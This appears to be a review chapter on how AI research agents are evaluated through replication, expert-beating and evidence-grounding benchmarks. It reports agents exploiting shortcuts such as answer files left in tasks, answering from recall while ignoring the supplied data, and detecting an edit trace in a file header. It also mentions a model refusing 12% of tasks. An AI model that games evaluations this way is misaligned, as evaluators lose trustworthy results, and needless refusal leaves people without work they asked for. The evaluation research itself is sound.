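Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of successful agents and report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that 15 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard had errors, such as wrong reference answers. Another problem was that 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that the original researchers had left with their code. These problems had been hard to notice when agents were too weak to reach them. Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. The best agent scored 100% on the corrected set of 39.

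PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) gives an agent a machine learning paper and requires it to write the code from scratch. A detailed rubric awards credit for separate parts of the work. PRBench (2026) tests full reproduction on 30 physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and no agent reproduced any paper from beginning to end.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agent has to use each field's specialist software. In one task, it simulates how light passes through a grating made of several layers. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours building and checking the tasks, or about ten hours per task.

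The agent can see the paper's results, unlike in ReplicationBench, so a correct number alone is little evidence that it reproduced the work. The agent has to submit a program that generates its results. The evaluators delete the earlier output, rerun the program in a fresh environment without internet access and grade only the new output. A program that only printed the paper's number would score poorly, because the rubric also requires the raw simulation output and the analysis that leads from it to the number.

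Each task's score is the weighted sum R = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the score from 0 to 1 on condition i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A paper counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9. The typical rubric has 38 conditions. If they all had equal weight, an agent could fail at most three and still exceed 0.9.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers. Seventy-one of the papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. The agents were better at building and running simulations than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim. In a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for validating the result.

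Claude Fable 5.1 came second, less than one percentage point behind. That order is uncertain because the grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the ten models tested and comes from the same company as the winner. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused 12% of the tasks, and the older Claude Opus 5 attempted those in its place.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, withholds the original paper from the agent. The agent gets a research question, raw data and related papers, and writes a report. In one of the 40 tasks, it gets estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes and has to work out what they imply about a hypothetical type of low-mass particle. A score of 50 means the agent's work is as good as the original paper, and a higher score means it is better. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5.

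| Test | What the agent gets | How the work is graded | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard, as corrected by Nadgir and colleagues | Code, data and basic instructions | Answers to questions about the output | 100% (June 2026) |
| ReplicationBench | Masked paper and data | Numbers within the authors' tolerances | 22% (2025) |
| PaperBenchX | Paper and specialist software | Rubric applied to regenerated evidence | 59% on average, 14% of papers in full (October 2026) |
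| ResearchClawBench | Question, data and related papers | Rubric on which 50 matches the original paper | 21.5 (June 2026) |

The scores in the table use different scales and come from different generations of models, so they do not show how much harder one test is than another. ResearchClawBench scores agents with a rubric based on the original paper's results, although that paper is meant to be a standard of quality and not the only right answer. One of the most common failures was a mismatch with the expected experimental method, and some of the methods marked as mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives.

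### Do CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench conflict?

Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, write that these two tests produce "directly conflicting results" on "the same scientific task". One suggests that AI can reproduce research, and the other that it does so poorly. Bisht and colleagues conclude that at least one of the tests must fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure.

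This does not follow, because agents get the original code in CORE-Bench Hard but are forbidden to download it in ReplicationBench. In the lake task, an agent with the code could run the makers' script, while an agent without it would have to work out from a description how to correct for the new thermometer. An agent could be good at the first and bad at the second, so a high score on one test and a low score on the other could both be accurate.

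The apparent conflict also comes partly from comparing different agents. When the same models were run on both benchmarks in 2025, the gap was small. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on CORE-Bench Hard and 18% on ReplicationBench, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.9% and 19%. The near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench came later, from newer models and better scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues found that changing only the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on the corrected tasks from 51% to 95%. Ye and colleagues used only a simple scaffold and acknowledge that others might improve the results.

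The choice of subject probably explains less. Nadgir and colleagues also built 19 tasks from other fields, including ten in engineering and five in physics, and two agents got all of them right, though these agents still had the original code.

Bisht and colleagues are right to question the validity of CORE-Bench Hard, but the best evidence is the list of faulty tasks, not the contrast with ReplicationBench. A better comparison would test the same agent on the same papers with and without their code.

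Some evidence suggests that agents can do well without the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. Both standards are looser than requiring a close numerical match, and a random guess would get the sign right about half the time.

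### What the filters leave out

The requirements that make a paper easy to turn into a test also exclude a lot of research.

| Requirement in ReplicationBench | Research that it excludes |
|---|---|
| The data already exist | Work whose main contribution is making new observations |
| The computing takes under six hours | Large simulations and analyses of very large datasets |
| The results are numbers | Conceptual arguments, qualitative descriptions and explanations |
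| The code and data reproduce the result | Papers with errors, missing data or unclear methods |
| An author helps to write the tasks | Papers whose authors are unavailable or unwilling |

Some papers with computationally intensive calculations can still qualify if those calculations are a minority of the work. The authors then supply the intermediate results, and the agent skips that part. This keeps the test's computing requirements manageable, but the agent never has to decide how to use limited computing resources on a large simulation.

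The most important requirement may be that papers reproduce. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used AI to check 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Many may be minor, but a strict filter would still remove most of the articles. An agent in ReplicationBench can assume that any difference from the published result is its own mistake, but in real research the published result may be wrong.

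CORE-Bench has a similar bias. Its papers come from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code in a form that others can run. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) points out that this favours projects that were already reproducible.

*ReplicatorBench* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It contains 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and agents must find suitable new data to test them. According to the Center for Open Science, some of the claims failed to replicate. An agent that assumes every published claim is true will therefore get some wrong.

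ReplicationBench provides only weak evidence that reproducible papers make easier tasks. Ye and colleagues made an additional set of tasks from 11 papers whose authors had used software that regenerates results automatically. They thought this set was slightly easier, perhaps because those authors had already simplified the workflow, but only four of the seven models scored higher on it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower (19% instead of 22%). Scores on this small set can vary by about five percentage points between runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

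Bisht and colleagues note that journals favour positive results, so models learn little from failed experiments. The same bias affects tasks made from papers, so an agent will rarely get a question that the data cannot answer.

### From replication to new research

Ye and colleagues chose replication because they believe an agent that can faithfully repeat expert work is likely to be reliable in real research. They do not test this belief by comparing the agents' replication scores with the agents' performance on new projects.

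The strongest reason to agree is that many of the same mistakes would matter in both replication and new research. An agent that mixes up two sources of gas when repeating a study could do the same in a new one, with no published number to reveal the error. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, also argues that papers leave out so many details that replicating them requires forming and testing hypotheses, much as open-ended research does. This is plausible for PaperBenchX, where the agent often has to choose simulation settings that the paper does not give, but less so for the star-counting task, which lists every condition.

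Replication leaves out some of the hardest decisions in research, because the agent is given the question and the method and knows that an answer exists. One of the additional tasks in ReplicationBench asks the agent to find "the three distinct local maxima" in the distribution of the masses of black holes in colliding pairs. These peaks are at about 10, 19 and 33 times the mass of the Sun. An agent that finds only two knows that it should keep looking, whereas the astronomers who first analysed the data had to find out whether there were any peaks and whether they were real or just noise.

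Researchers on a new project also need to judge whether their own results are right. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This hardly matters when a testbed has the reference answer, but on a new question a scientist would have little idea which results to check.

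For these reasons, failure at replication is more informative than success. An agent that cannot reach a known result when given the question and method is unlikely to be reliable without them, unless the failure is due to a poor scaffold or a wrong reference answer. An agent that succeeds has shown that it can carry out an analysis someone else designed, which is useful but is only part of doing research.

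## Improving on an expert's solution

In some testbeds, the agent has to try to beat a published result rather than just replicate it. *ResearchGym* supplies the data, scoring code and comparison methods from five conference papers but withholds each paper's proposed method. The agent has to devise its own method and try to outperform strong human baselines.

Tasks of this kind start with a working program and a fixed metric, such as the error of the program's forecasts. The agent changes the program, runs it on development data, keeps or drops the change based on the new score, and repeats until its time runs out. The testbed's makers then score the final program on held-out data. They do not need to know the best possible answer, so an agent can score higher than any person has.

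### Putting different metrics on one scale

Testbed makers cannot average an error in cubic metres per second with a percentage of correct labels, so they convert each result to a common scale. A simple one puts the starting program at 0 and the expert's solution at 1:

score = (agent − starter) ÷ (expert − starter)

Suppose the starter forecasts a river's flow with an average error of 10.0 cubic metres per second, the expert's program has an error of 8.0, and the agent's 7.5. The agent's score is (7.5 − 10.0) ÷ (8.0 − 10.0) = 1.25, so its improvement over the starter is 25% larger than the expert's. The formula also works when higher numbers are better, because the top and bottom of the fraction change sign together.

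The score depends heavily on the two reference points. If the expert's error were 9.9, the agent's 7.5 would score 25, and the task would count as much as 25 tasks on which the agent only matched the expert. If the starter's error were 20.0, the same 7.5 would score 1.04. The agent beats the expert in every case, so a count of wins is steadier than an average score, though it doesn't measure the size of each win.

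The solutions that agents start from vary a lot. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on open-source language models, describes practice tasks that start from a published method, a method with a part removed, or a deliberately simplified program. An agent that beats a simplified program may only have restored what was taken out.

Studies also define their scales differently. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns papers into research tasks, sets 1 at a theoretical limit or an idealised target, such as the score of a solution with access to information the agent lacks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) sets 1 at a perfect score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain by the metric's full theoretical range. *Scientist World* (2026) sets 0 at the score of the source paper's method and divides gains by the spread among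 leading agents. The table applies each scale to one imaginary result, in which the starter labels 60% of images correctly, the expert's program 80% and the agent's program 85%.

| Scale | Gain | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter at 0, expert at 1 | 25 points over the starter | 20 points, from starter to expert | 1.25 |
| *RSI-Forge* | 25 points over the starter | 35 points, if the idealised target is 95% | 0.71 |
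| Chen and colleagues | 25 points over the starter | 40 points, from starter to perfect | 0.63 |
| Zou and colleagues | 25 points over the starter | 100 points, the whole range | 0.25 |
| *Scientist World* | 5 points over the paper's method | 4 points, if that is the spread among agents | 125, before a final rescaling |

The expert's program would score 0.57 on the *RSI-Forge* scale, so an agent beats it with any higher score. A score of 0.6 would beat the expert's program on that scale but clearly lose to it on the scale in the first row.

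### REE

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) presents a "Research Entrance Exam" of 100 open-ended problems from 23 domains in five scientific areas. The problems come from active research, and specialists in the relevant field reviewed each one. The agent gets a working starter and up to 12 hours to improve it. Xuan then scores the result against an established expert solution, evaluated under comparable conditions.

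Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of the 100 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. Two other agents also beat it on most problems, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026). The final scores came from hidden test cases, so the agents could not fit their programs directly to those cases.

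Each agent had only one run per problem, but this hardly affects the main finding. If the agents and the experts were equally good, an agent would win about 50 times by chance, and 86 wins would be almost impossible. Chance could easily explain the difference between 86 and 81, though. It could also have decided some individual problems, since EconoTimes reports that Claude won by more than five points on 72 of them, which leaves 14 narrower wins.

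Both leading agents beat the expert solution within the first two hours on average, and their best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods of the field. They probably beat it because an established method has to work in many places, while the agent only has to do well on one task. The expert in the river example may have written a program for any river. An agent that works on a single river can add a correction for the snow that melts upstream every April, which will improve its score on held-out data from the same river. The correction gives the river's managers better forecasts, but it may add very little to the science of river forecasting.

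### Tailored programs and general solvers

Operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, routing and similar decisions, is a good test of tailoring because its general-purpose solvers are already strong. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) deals with job shops, where each job must pass through several machines in a set order and the aim is usually to finish everything as early as possible. On three established problem families, the agents found schedules better than the best published ones. For one problem with 100,000 operations, the agent improved the schedule without expert help.

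The program the agent wrote for this problem then improved the schedules for all ten problems in the same family without further changes. It also closed two of them, meaning that their schedules are provably the best possible. The agents did best on problems with a structure that a general-purpose solver does not exploit.

Other results look much worse for agents. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026) lists four benchmarks on which agents trail expert algorithms and commercial solvers, with consistency across problems as their weakest point. These results are compatible with the better ones because an agent needs only one success to set a record on a single problem, while a benchmark with many unseen problems and a fixed amount of computing rewards a program that seldom does badly. The agents tested on the older benchmarks were probably weaker too.

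In a third study, *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), coding agents rewrote solvers that were already good, including some from programming contests. On a classic scheduling problem, they cut the average shortfall from 3.0% to between 1.0% and 1.7%. On an industrial cutting problem, where the starting solver came from a contest champion, they reduced waste only from 5.96% to 5.86% at best. These figures come from training data, meaning problems the agents could use while they worked, so they do not establish that the new solvers are better on problems the agents had not seen.

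### What the search strategy contributes

An agent's score reflects both its model and its scaffold. Zou and colleagues isolated one part of the scaffold, the strategy for choosing what to try next, by running six research agents with the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments. The 18 tasks cover areas of machine learning such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, and each starts from an established baseline. Every agent got 100 experiments per task and repeated each task three times, for a total of 324 runs.

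The simplest agent, Autoresearch, uses greedy hill climbing. It makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. The AI Scientist v2 uses tree search, storing many versions of the program so that it can return to a promising one and branch off from there. The two nearly tied for first place, and the agent with the most theoretically principled search method came last. On average, tree search raised the metric by 19.3% of its theoretical range, and greedy search by 19.2%.

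Greedy search did well on tasks where small changes often helped, and it stalled on tasks where most changes failed. For example, a new training algorithm may make a model worse until somebody also adjusts the learning rate. A greedy agent tries the algorithm, sees the score fall, and discards it without ever adjusting the learning rate. Zou and colleagues built a seventh agent that starts greedily and explores several branches once it gets stuck. It beat the other six, but Zou and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because they designed the agent after studying how those six behaved.

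Agents did better if they improved early, moved far from the original code and kept to a few directions. The variety of their solutions, the amount of text they generated and the hours they took had no significant association with the final score. Every agent had 100 experiments, so these results do not rule out a benefit from running more.

People who work on a series of related problems usually carry something over from one to the next, but most testbeds prevent this by starting each task afresh. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) let five agents keep their code, hypotheses and procedures across nine families of related tasks. On average, the agents reached better solutions sooner. In some cases the benefit disappeared because the agent stuck too closely to an old solution, searched poorly afterwards or submitted the wrong candidate.

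### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as people intend. Anthropic has tested agents on two kinds of alignment problem that have a metric.

The first is weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The usual metric, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 90% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 84% after training on the weak model's answers, the method has recovered (84 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 80% of the gap.

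Wen and colleagues (2026) had several agents work on this problem in parallel, scored them by how well the stronger model performed, and reported that the agents did better than people had. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among the cases in which agents beat experts on a fixed metric, but describes the human comparison as "bounded". Because the people's effort was limited, the result does not show how well they would have done with more time.

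The second study, by Chen and colleagues, covers ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Methods could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluators disqualified any that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

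Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gaps they closed. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If the third fraction is zero or below, the overall score is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark, which is hard to do by exploiting a weakness in one of them.

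For all ten failures, a model trained with the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. In separate audits, another AI model held adversarial conversations with the trained model, which behaved better than the untrained model in almost every case.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and doing so took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

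Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was far from equal. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again. This matters a great deal because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that helps on three benchmarks but slightly hurts on a fourth can score zero. An agent that saw this result could fix the problem in its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

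The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Suppose every method truly closes 50% of the gap, and the measurement has a typical error (one standard deviation) of five percentage points. The best of 150 methods would then appear to close about 63%, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would appear to close about 55%. The agents would appear to lead by eight points even if their ideas were no better. Luck cannot easily explain the gains on the unseen benchmark and in the audits, but those tests compared the agents' methods with an untrained model, so they do not show how large the agents' lead over the researchers was.

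The difference in cost is harder to dispute. Model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, plus computing for the experiments. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one untested idea. They conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find.

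### What it takes to beat an expert

When a study reports that an agent beat an expert, the comparison may be with a person who worked on the same task or with a program that someone wrote years earlier for another purpose.

| Study | The expert's side | The agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Xuan | An established solution to the problem | Up to 12 hours of changes aimed at the metric |
| Chen and colleagues | Ideas that took up to eight hours, with no chance to test them | About 150 scored methods in up to 48 hours |
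| *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* | Existing solvers, some from contests | New versions of the solvers, scored on the problems used to improve them |
| *RSI-Forge* | The paper's method, rebuilt and run in the same testbed | A new method, scored on held-out data |

*RSI-Forge* rebuilds the paper's method in the testbed, so it runs under the same conditions as the agent's. This removes one source of unfairness, since a number copied from a paper may come from different data or a faster computer. But a badly rebuilt method would make the agent look better than it is. Even a faithful copy was developed for its creators' own purposes, and someone who spent a day adjusting it to the new metric might well improve it.

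RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2025) became the model for comparing agents with people under time limits. Agents and human experts tried to improve starting solutions to the same seven machine learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

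Those agents are long out of date, but a short time limit still favours an agent, because people spend their first hours reading code that it takes in within minutes. A fair test would give the expert the same starter, development data, computing and hours as the agent, and report several attempts by each. This would be expensive. At the rate that Chen and colleagues paid, one 12-hour attempt at each of REE's 100 problems would cost $180,000, and the organisers would also have to find specialists in 23 domains.

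Comparing the agent's program with the existing one is enough for a laboratory that only wants a better program, and REE is good evidence that the agent's version will often be better. But REE does not show whether agents are better researchers than people, because the people did not get another 12 hours to improve their own programs.

### How much of research is improvement?

Much scientific research consists of improving a measurable result, such as an algorithm's speed, a forecast's accuracy or a material's strength. The job-shop agents did this when they beat records set by human researchers. The agents in REE mostly adapted or combined known methods, but that is not a strong objection, since plenty of good human papers do the same.

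*Scientist World* gives a rough idea of how much research fits this pattern. Its selection began with 124,816 papers, and the first filter left 21,354, or 17%. The filter removed low-quality papers and several common kinds of research, namely papers that mainly contributed a theory, a benchmark, a dataset or a single finding. The true share of papers that improve a method is probably higher, because some of the low-quality papers would have done so too.

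Kirgis and colleagues argue that these tasks leave out the hard part of research. In their view, improving a metric step by step cannot lead an agent to good hypotheses, a decision about what evidence would settle a question, or the realisation that an approach has failed and it should start again. When they gave agents open-ended questions from two unpublished papers, the agents managed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

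As in replication, the makers of a fixed-metric task have already chosen the question, and the agent may be able to assume that an improvement exists. *K2-Horizon* built its practice tasks so that at least one change would raise the score.

The study of alignment failures offers some evidence for each view. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to performance, so the agents seem able to choose a direction once they have a metric. But when the agents worked on a single benchmark, their results did not generalise. The project's success therefore depended on people deciding beforehand which benchmarks to combine. This suggests that improving a metric is real research, but that much of the difficulty is in finding a metric worth improving.

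For some problems, no such metric exists yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers cannot measure alignment directly and have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty. A researcher who misjudges what the proxies imply can make a systematic error that nobody detects. Even if an agent closes the whole gap on ten benchmarks, its scores may not show whether the model is safe to deploy.

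## Whether a correct answer came from the data

An agent asked a question about a dataset may be able to answer correctly without using the data, whereas it can't lower a program's forecasting error without changing the program. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an agent which of four genes identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon. The agent had a file of measurements from the tendon, but Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from it. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark's scoring rule gave the answer full marks.

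The answer was right, but it could not have come from measurements of the gene, because the gene was not in the file. The answer lacked what Zhang and Li call evidence grounding. An answer is grounded if it depends on the data supplied and changes when those data change.

### Recall and elimination

A task is contaminated when its answer is in the model's training data or on web pages the agent can reach. Ding and colleagues consider contamination most serious for tests built from published papers, because the model was very likely trained on the original papers, even if the answers are masked in the test's copies.

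General knowledge can have the same effect. PECAM1 is a standard marker of endothelial cells, so a model can give the right answer without having seen the tendon study. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can also reach PECAM1 by ruling them out.

An agent with internet access may find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak. A search result may reveal the benchmark's name or the question's identifier, or a page may contain the passage the question came from, or both the question and its answer.

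The available checks for recall are rough. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes one in which an agent is given a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and must state the effect size. If the answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value, the paper counts as possibly contaminated. Some matches will be luck, since an agent that picked a random number between 0 and 1 would come that close about 10% of the time.

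*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, compares their results on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff, at the same level of difficulty. It found no strong sign of contamination, but the cutoff dates are approximate and the groups are small.

The simplest check is to withhold the data. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5, without seeing any data, correctly answered 53% of the questions in BAISBench, the source of the tendon question. It answered only 35% of HeurekaBench's own questions, whose makers had checked them against the original studies' code and data.

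Multiple-choice questions make elimination easy. Models often beat chance when they see only the options, but *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes do this without a shortcut, by working out the question from the options and then answering it.

Questions without answer options allow shortcuts too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that a model had reached without a valid derivation, by guessing, trying many values or working backwards from an answer. Such shortcuts were rare on common problems (2.2%) but frequent on Olympiad-level problems (28.3%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (37.4%). Depending on the model, they accounted for 8% to 44% of the answers marked correct. A numerical search may be enough for a scientist who only needs a number, but an answer found that way should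 not count in a test of derivation.

### Why a single run cannot settle the matter

Suppose two agents load the complete tendon file, compare the four genes across cell types, find that PECAM1 is the most specific to endothelial cells, and answer PECAM1. The first agent would have named whichever gene was most specific, while the second would have answered PECAM1 whatever the comparison showed. Only the first agent's answer is grounded in the data, but the two logs are identical, so nobody can tell from them which agent is which.

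Zhang and Li generalize this point. For any run on the original data, one can construct two agents that both produce exactly that run but respond differently when the data change. A grader that sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, whether it is a program that compares answers or an expert or AI judge who reads every step.

Although a log cannot establish that an answer came from the data, it can rule this out if it shows that the agent never opened the data files. Zhang and Li do not discuss this exception to the argument.

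Comparing average scores with and without the data does not show whether an individual answer came from the data either. If an agent scores 95% with the data and 83% without, the data help on some questions. But the agent may have used the data on nearly all the questions, often only confirming what it already knew, or it may have ignored them on most.

### Changing the evidence

To check this, Zhang and Li run the same agent on several versions of the same data. In the lake task, they might shuffle the rows of the temperature table, which should leave the answer at 0.20 °C per decade. They might delete all readings after 1991, so that nobody could calculate the trend to 2020. Or they might alter the readings so that the lake cools by 0.20 °C per decade, and an answer based on the data would then be −0.20.

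The real files contain single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. For every question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic in advance. For the tendon question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support the gene with the largest difference. They then made three edited versions:

- The preserved version has its cells and genes in a different order and new labels for cells and donors. The statistic stays the same.
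- The withdrawn version lacks PECAM1, so the statistic no longer exists for the correct option.
- The reversed version has the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, swapped in every cell. The data now support PAX7.

Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the editing. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name in the header of a compressed file. After that, they put every version, including the original, through a program that rewrites the files in a standard form.

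### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of cases in which the agent meets three conditions:

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′]

Here a(E), a(W) and a(R) are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, c is the reference answer, and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. Flag(W) means that the agent explicitly states that the question cannot be answered from the withdrawn data. The agent therefore has to answer correctly on the original data, react when the evidence is withdrawn, and change its answer to match the reversed data. The formula omits the preserved version, which serves as a check that harmless edits do not change the answer.

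Six agents ran the tendon question a total of 16 times on each version of the data. All 16 runs on the original data gave the correct answer, PECAM1, so ordinary accuracy was 100%.

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, with a statement that the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
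| 11 (all other runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

EGA on this question is 3 ÷ 16, or 19%. The two runs in the middle row are consistent with elimination. Those agents could still rule out the other options when PECAM1 was missing, but they changed their answer when the data contradicted PECAM1. The other 11 runs are consistent with recall. These patterns of behaviour do not show what happened inside the model.

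After the swap, the benchmark still used PECAM1 as the reference answer, so it gave full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the new evidence and no marks to the five that followed it.

### Results on 18 questions

BAISBench has 193 questions of this type, based on 41 published studies. A single statistic could decide the answer to only 22 of them, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the benchmark's reference answer. For one of the four, the gene named in the reference answer was missing from the data files.

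The test covered three Claude models in the Claude Code scaffold and two GPT-5.6 models in Codex, with three runs per version of the data. Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, had one run per version. No agent had internet access.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
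| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | Not run | 39% |

The three Claude agents in Claude Code averaged 95% with data, 83% without and 41% for EGA. They gave the same answer on the preserved version 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated a run on unchanged data. The larger changes on the other versions are therefore unlikely to be random variation.

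Without the evidence, these agents still got 77% of the possible credit. They said in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the reference answer anyway. When the data pointed to a different answer, they followed the data 61% of the time and kept the original answer 30% of the time.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, had the highest EGA. This may partly be because it has less background knowledge, but it also often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing, and the formula counts that as a reaction. Under a stricter version that requires an explicit statement, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. With only six agents and 18 questions, the difference between the two rankings could also be due to chance.

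### Hiding the gene names

Agents might ignore reversed evidence because they cannot analyse it, or because they already have an answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the data and text with a meaningless code, leaving the measurements unchanged.

Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% with names to 27% with codes, close to chance with four options. With data, it hardly changed (94% with names and 91% with codes). Using codes also increased the share of runs in which the agents followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, and raised EGA from 39% to 69%. The agents were evidently capable of the analysis, so prior knowledge is the most likely reason they had ignored its result when they saw the names.

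Agents followed reversals in 62% of runs where they had given the right answer without data and in 57% of the others. This fits the explanation less well, because if knowledge competes with data, agents should resist a reversal most on questions they can answer without data. Zhang and Li consider the experiment with hidden names the more direct test, but they accept that replacing names with codes also removes other clues and that prior knowledge may not be the only explanation.

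Results on four synthetic problems from *GeneBench-Pro*, a genetics benchmark, show the opposite. The data were simulated, so the agents had little to recall. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference between patients and healthy controls as 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87. The correct values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it failed both times, although its answer had changed sign with the data.

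Compared with their own earlier answers, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should have 53% of the time across the four problems. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so there is no sign that the agents were ignoring the evidence, and mostly they were not accurate enough to pass.

### Should an agent believe data that contradict known biology?

The reversed files contain false data, which a good biologist might notice. In one question, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, from the rods to the cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found the mismatch, sensibly concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods".

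Zhang and Li write that EGA does not penalise prior knowledge, but in this case it does, because an agent that distrusts the altered data for a good reason, and says so, fails the third condition. The wording of the tendon question is also a problem. It asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and editing the file cannot change what the original researchers did. A fairer score would give credit to any agent that reports the conflict, whichever answer it chooses.

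This objection explains only some of the failures. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals were biologically plausible, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, and the agents followed only 67% of those. The low EGA therefore partly reflects a failure to use evidence and partly reflects asking agents to accept implausible data.

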